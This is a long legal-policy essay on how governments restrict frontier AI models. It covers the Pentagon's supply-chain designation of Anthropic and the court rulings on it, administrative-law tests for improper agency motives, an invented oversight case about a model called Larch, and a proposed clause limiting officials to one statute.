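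Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that disagreement could make an American company a potential saboteur. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then removed the labels. It also appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other case was over.

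Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in military supply during an active conflict.

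Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, almost entirely for Anthropic. She held that the officials had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a prior hearing, and misapplied § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. She read the statute as covering covert acts, not open arguments over a contract. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The record contained no discussion of a milder measure, and the government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. In early September Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, and the company did still have that status under the 2018 Act.

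On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Act covers "any person", whereas § 3252 covers only an adversary. The majority took the Act's verb "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a developer manipulates its model every time it trains a new version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversion by deceptive means.

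The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). So the Pentagon's reason fell outside one statutory definition but within another, on much the same facts. Anyone drafting a list of grounds for blocking AI models should expect officials to rely on the broadest verb in it.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI. That is hard to reconcile with a filing in California, in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights, since Anthropic's agreement to the term would not have removed that fear. The unpredictability of AI does not explain the decision either. Bloomberg Government's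 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges raised it at the hearing in May, but Lin noted a concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which makes unpredictability a weak reason to exclude only Anthropic.

Lin's account of the motive is the more persuasive one for the public bans, given what Trump, Hegseth and Michael wrote at the time. Its advantage is smaller for the narrower exclusion from military systems, because an army can sincerely doubt a supplier that reserves the right to refuse some uses.

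On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request, and the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

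### In defence of wider goals

Some people think officials should be able to consider purposes beyond those a legislature wrote down. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government.

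There is a good general argument for this. The legislators who wrote the 2010 and 2018 supply chain laws were thinking of malicious code and hostile states, and probably did not imagine an American supplier that trains its product to follow the supplier's own values. Governments also have to weigh alliances, jobs and military strength together, whereas a safety statute deals with one subject. Voters can hold a president responsible for that balance, and they elected Obama after he told them he opposed Yucca Mountain.

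Elected officials should be able to weigh new matters, but this does not justify an agency doing so under a statute written for something else. Legislators are also elected, and asking them to consider a new matter forces the government to state its real aim in front of its opponents.

Yucca Mountain is the hardest of the three cases for this alternative. Congress would neither repeal the duty nor pay for the work, so the NRC could reasonably think that elected politicians were content to let the project end. Kavanaugh answered that Congress often funds large projects in steps, and that a gap in funding does not cancel a law. On emergency contraception, either administration could have asked Congress for an age limit, but it would then have had to defend its objection as a moral or political one. The Pentagon didn't need a new law to stop buying Claude. Lin agreed that it could choose another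 supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. If the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" from every AI company, it could have asked Congress to require that term in military contracts.

Asking the legislature for a wider mandate can take many years. The FDA claimed power over cigarettes in 1996, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that power, and Congress granted it only in 2009. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so waiting for a mandate did serious harm, though the delay also produced a more careful law, which gave the FDA detailed powers and forbade it to ban cigarettes outright.

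A thirteen-year delay would be far too long for AI, but Congress can move faster in an obvious emergency. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of receiving the Treasury's proposal, even though the House voted down the first version. A temporary ground for blocking a release over dangers the statute doesn't list would cover the time legislators need to act. That ground should not extend to jobs, diplomacy or military contracts, because a government can already pursue those goals through subsidies, treaties and its own purchasing without blocking the release of a safe model.

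## How courts and commissions can check an agency that exceeds its mandate

A developer that suspects an agency of blocking its model to win a contract or to punish criticism can ask a court to overturn the order. American, English and European Union judges apply different tests, which work best where the legislature has listed the permitted reasons for blocking a model.

### The legal tests

Most American challenges rest on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law under which courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, on the ground that carmakers planned to fit belts that owners could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the regulator because the regulator had never considered requiring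 airbags alone. The Court also listed other faults that make a decision arbitrary, including relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. To win on that ground, a developer must show that a factor influenced the agency and that the statute excludes that factor.

The agency's error was easier to prove in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) because the Environmental Protection Agency had stated its reasons. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any pollutant from new cars that, in its judgement, contributed to dangerous air pollution. The agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because doing so might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that such reasons had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases contributed to dangerous air pollution. An AI agency that cleared a dangerous model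 to help a trade deal would make the same mistake. But American courts rarely review an agency's refusal to enforce a law against one company, so an AI statute would have to provide for that review.

In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the agency gave a lawful but contrived reason for its decision. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted a citizenship question on the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had decided much earlier and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. The Supreme Court found that the evidence could have supported his choice, but rejected his explanation by five votes to four. It also said that political influence alone does not invalidate a decision. A challenger normally needs strong evidence of bad faith before a judge will look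 beyond the file the agency has assembled.

English courts check whether a minister used a power for the purpose for which Parliament granted it. In Padfield v Minister of Agriculture (1968), dairy farmers near London complained about the price the national milk board paid them. The minister could refer such complaints to a committee, but refused. One of his officials had written that, if the committee sided with the farmers, the minister would be expected to act on its report. The House of Lords held that he could not use his discretion to defeat the purpose of the Act. He then referred the complaint, the committee upheld it, and he declined to follow its advice.

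EU courts can annul a decision for misuse of powers. In Giuffrida v Council (1976), the Council of the EU had held a competition for a post solely to appoint an official who was already doing the job. A losing candidate sued and won. A challenger needs "objective, relevant and consistent" evidence that the institution's only or main purpose was improper. Few challengers have such evidence, though in Giuffrida the Council had more or less admitted its aim.

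### Why a list of grounds helps

Under an open standard, the legislature might have intended almost any factor to count. In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Supreme Court considered a statute that lets the president bar foreigners whose entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Court wrote that the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause" and upheld restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims.

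A closed list of criteria lets a judge check an agency's order against the statute. If the statute covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, an order citing the developer's attitude to the press is unlawful on its face. An agency that hides such a motive has to claim a listed danger instead, and the judge can test that claim. The agency needs a laboratory result to support it and has to explain why a rival's model with the same result is still on sale.

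A list of statutory criteria gives less protection if its terms cover ordinary conduct, as "manipulate" did in the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic. The court held that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reported. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

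### An improper motive behind a real danger

Even a well-drafted list of criteria may not stop an official who has an improper motive but also good evidence. In the earlier example, Larch really would help novices attack a power grid, but the minister also resents its developer. Because the minister's stated reason is genuine, the argument that defeated Ross would fail here.

The three legal systems treat mixed motives differently. In an American free-speech case, once the developer shows that its criticism was a substantial motive for the order, the government must prove that it would have issued the same order anyway. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed in ruling for Anthropic in August that proving it could have done so is not enough. An EU court would uphold the order unless its main purpose was to act on the grudge. An English court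 might find the order unlawful if the grudge had materially influenced it, but would normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been the same without it.

The American rule suits dangerous models best. Under it, Larch stays off the market if the government proves that the agency would have blocked any model with the same results.

### Where court review falls short

Judges defer to the executive on national security because they lack its information and expertise. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on such assessments, according to CCIA. Judge Lin deferred too, but first checked whether officials had made the assessment they were defending. The law firm Jones Walker describes her method as testing the claim against the agency's own words and timing. The Pentagon's file contained no concern about Anthropic as a supplier before 2 March, one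 business day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The Pentagon's main justification also changed within a week during the lawsuit. On 17 March an official warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but on 24 March the official wrote only about the risk from future updates. A judge can notice both problems without expertise in AI, but a more careful official could avoid them by compiling the file before the order and keeping the justification consistent.

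Secret evidence makes that kind of check harder. American courts can read classified material without showing it to the company, so the company can't contest it. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran, the group that had earlier won its case in Britain, because the State Department had kept it on the US terrorist list without letting it answer even the unclassified evidence. The court sent the decision back to the department but left the group on the list. The department removed it in September 2012, after the court had set a deadline.

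Export controls are largely exempt from the ordinary tests. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, most of the APA does not apply to functions under the Export Control Reform Act. The parts that do not apply include section 553 and sections 701 to 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Section 553 requires public notice and comment before an agency makes a rule. Sections 701 to 706 provide for judicial review, including review of whether an agency's action was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The two exceptions to this exemption concern the procedure for penalising people who break the rules. A developer could therefore ignore an order and contest the fine at a hearing, but it would risk criminal prosecution.

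Congress had put the same exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The National Academies observed that this was the only major export-control statute to exempt the Commerce Department from the APA's provisions on judicial review. The exemption for arms exports looks narrower. *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, a regulation of the US firearms agency ATF, lifts the APA's requirements for making rules and deciding cases but does not mention judicial review. Advance public notice of export decisions would give buyers time to stock up. This explains the exemption from notice much better than the exemption from later judicial review.

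A developer can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that an order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did in California, or that officials acted wholly outside their powers, though courts accept the second argument only when the violation is obvious. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang made the second argument after the Commerce Department restricted its American supplies over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not include human rights among the grounds for restrictions. The D.C. Circuit held that the claim would probably fail, because the department could reasonably treat human rights as part of foreign policy. The best such argument against the June letter to Anthropic would have been that answering a foreign customer's question is not an export. That may well be right, but the department had a plausible reply,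 which might have been enough for a court to uphold the letter.

If an official informally asks a company to delay a model and it agrees, a court may treat the delay as voluntary, leaving nothing to challenge. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. But a developer would have to prove that an official had threatened it, and be willing to accuse its own regulator. Customers are in a weaker position. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users could not sue over government pressure on platforms because they could not show that it had caused the platforms to remove their posts.

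An agency's delay in ruling can have the same effect as a request not to publish. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas company to take its designs for 3D-printed guns offline until it had an official ruling on whether export law covered them. The company applied in June 2013 and got its answer in June 2015, a month after it sued. Courts can deal more easily with a clear informal order. The government argued that Defense Secretary Hegseth's social media post banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic was not a reviewable decision, partly because he had no power to issue such a ban. Judge Lin rejected this argument because it would let officials avoid review by exceeding their authority.

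Finally, a ruling may come too late. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in California 17 days after filing. At that speed, a lawsuit filed on the day of the June letter would have produced an injunction on 29 June, the day before the government lifted the controls. Legion LegalTech, the customer that did sue, said every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no judge ruled on the government's theory.

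Delay can even lead a court to excuse an agency's original mistake. The Pentagon claimed urgency and gave Anthropic no advance notice, then heard and rejected the company's objections. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

### What a commission can add

A commission can collect evidence of motive before anyone sues, and it can see the agency's files without having to prove bad faith. Its simplest tool is a rule requiring the agency to give written reasons with the order. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the Pentagon's letter on 4 March but the formal determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. If the agency must file its reasons with the order and can rely only on those reasons later, it cannot change its justification after a lawyer finds a weakness. New evidence could still support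 a new order.

The commission should also receive a log of officials' contacts about each model with ministers, the White House, political advisers and rival developers. The US communications regulator already requires lobbyists to file a summary of most private meetings about a pending rule, usually within two business days. The log would record who asked for what, and whether they asked before or after the test results arrived, but it would not stop a president from giving instructions. Officials could leave out a call made on a private phone, so the statute should penalise omissions and protect staff who report them.

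Access to classified files matters for the same reason. Cleared staff can check whether an intelligence report is about this model or AI in general, and whether the report was written before the order. They can then give the developer a summary to respond to.

Comparison with similar cases is probably the strongest tool. The agency would have to list every model it had cleared in the past year with similar results and explain why it treated this one differently. In the earlier example, the agency blocked a model after its developer made public criticisms but did not block a quieter rival's model, which gave a 61 per cent chance of retaliation. Suppose the log also shows that a political adviser asked about the developer before the tests were finished, and that advisers do this in 50 per cent of retaliatory cases and 5 per cent of honest ones. If the three signs are independent, the chance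 of retaliation rises to 94 per cent. A court would struggle to assemble that evidence in weeks, because two of the three signs come from files the developer has never seen.

These checks do little for a developer whose model stays off the market during the review. The commission therefore needs the power to suspend an order within days, or to narrow it so that existing customers keep access. It should use that power sparingly when the order stops a developer from publishing weights.

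Reports to the legislature deal with abuses that no single case reveals, such as a run of informal requests to one company. But officials can reduce the reports to a formality. The statute Hegseth used required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, and he sent six identical letters that discussed none. It would be better for the commission to write the reports itself. De Mooy proposes a public log of extensions and waivers, a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress when the reviewing agency fails to report, and an expiry date for the agency's powers if the failures continue.

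### An order against Larch

In this invented case, an emergency order lapses unless a commission confirms it within 7 days and again within 30, as proposed earlier. Larch, a hosted model, completed six of the ten stages of a simulated attack on a power grid in a laboratory. Its developer criticised the minister on 20 March, and the laboratory reported the result on 27 March.

| Date | What happens |
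|---|---|
| 3 April | The agency orders Larch off the market, citing cyberattacks on infrastructure, and sends the commission its reasons, the classified test, the contact log and a list of similar models |
| 5 April | The commission gives the developer a summary of the test that leaves out the target |
| 7 April | The developer replies that its filter stops such requests |
| 10 April | The commission keeps the order for new customers, suspends it for existing ones, and has the laboratory test the filter |
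| 24 April | The laboratory reports that the filter stopped 96 of 100 attempts |
| 26 April | The commission cancels the order |
| 10 May | The commission reports to the legislature |

The file showed that the minister's adviser had phoned the agency about Larch on 22 March, five days before there were any results, and that the agency had cleared Rowan, a rival's model that also completed six stages, because Rowan had a filter. On 10 April the commission could not tell whether the agency was acting on a grudge or doubted Larch's filter, so it had the laboratory test both filters. Rowan's stopped 95 attempts, slightly fewer than Larch's.

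If Larch's filter had stopped only 40 attempts, the commission should have upheld the order. The adviser's call would have been just as improper, and the commission would have reported it, but the public would still have needed protection from the model. If both filters had failed, the fair response would have been to reopen Rowan's case rather than release Larch.

The developer still lost a week of service to existing customers and 23 days of new business. An official who wanted only to spoil a product launch might think that worthwhile. A commission can shorten this kind of abuse and make it more visible, but only compensation would cover the developer's losses. A right to compensation, however, might make an honest agency too slow to act.

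### Other powers an agency could use

An agency that loses before the commission may try a different statute. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the laws that an American administration might use and concluded that they could not support a complete licensing system, though several could achieve part of one. An agency would need much less power to stop a single model than to run a complete licensing system.

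| Power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get access | Generally do not cover software already open to the public |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Defense Production Act | Put government contracts first and allocate resources, possibly including computing power | Presidents have used it mainly to increase production |
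| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including servers | Bullock and colleagues thought its use unlikely |
| Procurement and supply chain law | Exclude a developer from government systems | Does not stop sales to the public |

Export controls are weakest against openly published model weights, the danger that most needs early action. Bullock and colleagues explain that these controls generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain without restriction. They work well against a hosted model such as Fable 5, but an ordinary safety order could also have stopped it.

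According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the emergency economic powers are an even weaker basis for the June order, largely because of the exemption for informational materials. In 2020 President Trump used the same Act against the video app TikTok, and federal judges blocked the ban partly because of that exemption, since users exchange films, photographs and news through the app. Congress passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

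Court review is stronger for procurement decisions than for export controls. Under the 2018 supply chain Act, a company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). But exclusion from government contracts can still pressure a developer over a release, because the developer may give way on the release to keep the contracts.

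### The exclusive-route clause

An exclusive-route clause allows officials to make a given decision under only one statute. For frontier AI, it could read: "No official may stop, suspend or restrict the release of a frontier model to a substantial class of users except under this Act." Unlike the FRONTIER Act's clause, it would apply whatever reason the official gives. It would have made the June letter unenforceable, because the letter covered every foreign national, which is a substantial class of users.

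Under this wording, the government could still bar sales to one named military laboratory or choose what software it buys, but the Pentagon could not forbid its contractors all dealings with a developer. Officials might try to evade this limit by naming customers one at a time, so a developer should be able to argue before the commission that a series of small bans amounts to a general one. The clause also needs a remedy, such as requiring a court to rule within days and the government to show that its order falls outside the clause.

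The main objection is that the clause would restrict the government too much in an emergency. American surveillance law offers a test of this objection. Since 1978 Congress has made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. In an emergency, the Act lets the attorney general authorise a wiretap at once and apply to a special court afterwards. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush nevertheless approved wiretaps without that court's permission. His lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorised military force, and that the Act's procedure was too slow.

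The complaint about speed was partly justified, because even an emergency wiretap required a good deal of legal work first. But Congress was willing to change the Act. It amended it that October, and in December it extended the time for applying to the court from 24 to 72 hours. In 2008 it extended the time to seven days and provided that only an express statute could authorize wiretaps by another route. An AI clause should include that last rule from the start, so that officials cannot find an exception in a general law about defence or trade.

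An AI statute could meet most emergencies in the same way. If a jailbreak on a Saturday night gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the agency could issue an emergency order that evening and defend it a week later. A temporary ground for action would cover a danger missing from the statute's list, and a judge could stand in for a commission that has lost its quorum. The clause would not stop the government from recovering stolen weights or disabling an enemy's copy, since neither action restricts a developer's release. In a war, a president might claim constitutional power to override the clause. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), partly because Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided not to.

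The objection is right about a statute with a slow or narrow emergency power. Anthropic's October draft may have had that weakness. If so, an exclusive-route clause would have closed off the alternatives. If Congress cannot agree on an emergency order that takes effect at once, it should leave the clause out. It could still end the exemption in section 4821 for orders about frontier models, which would let courts review those orders for arbitrariness without taking any power from the government.
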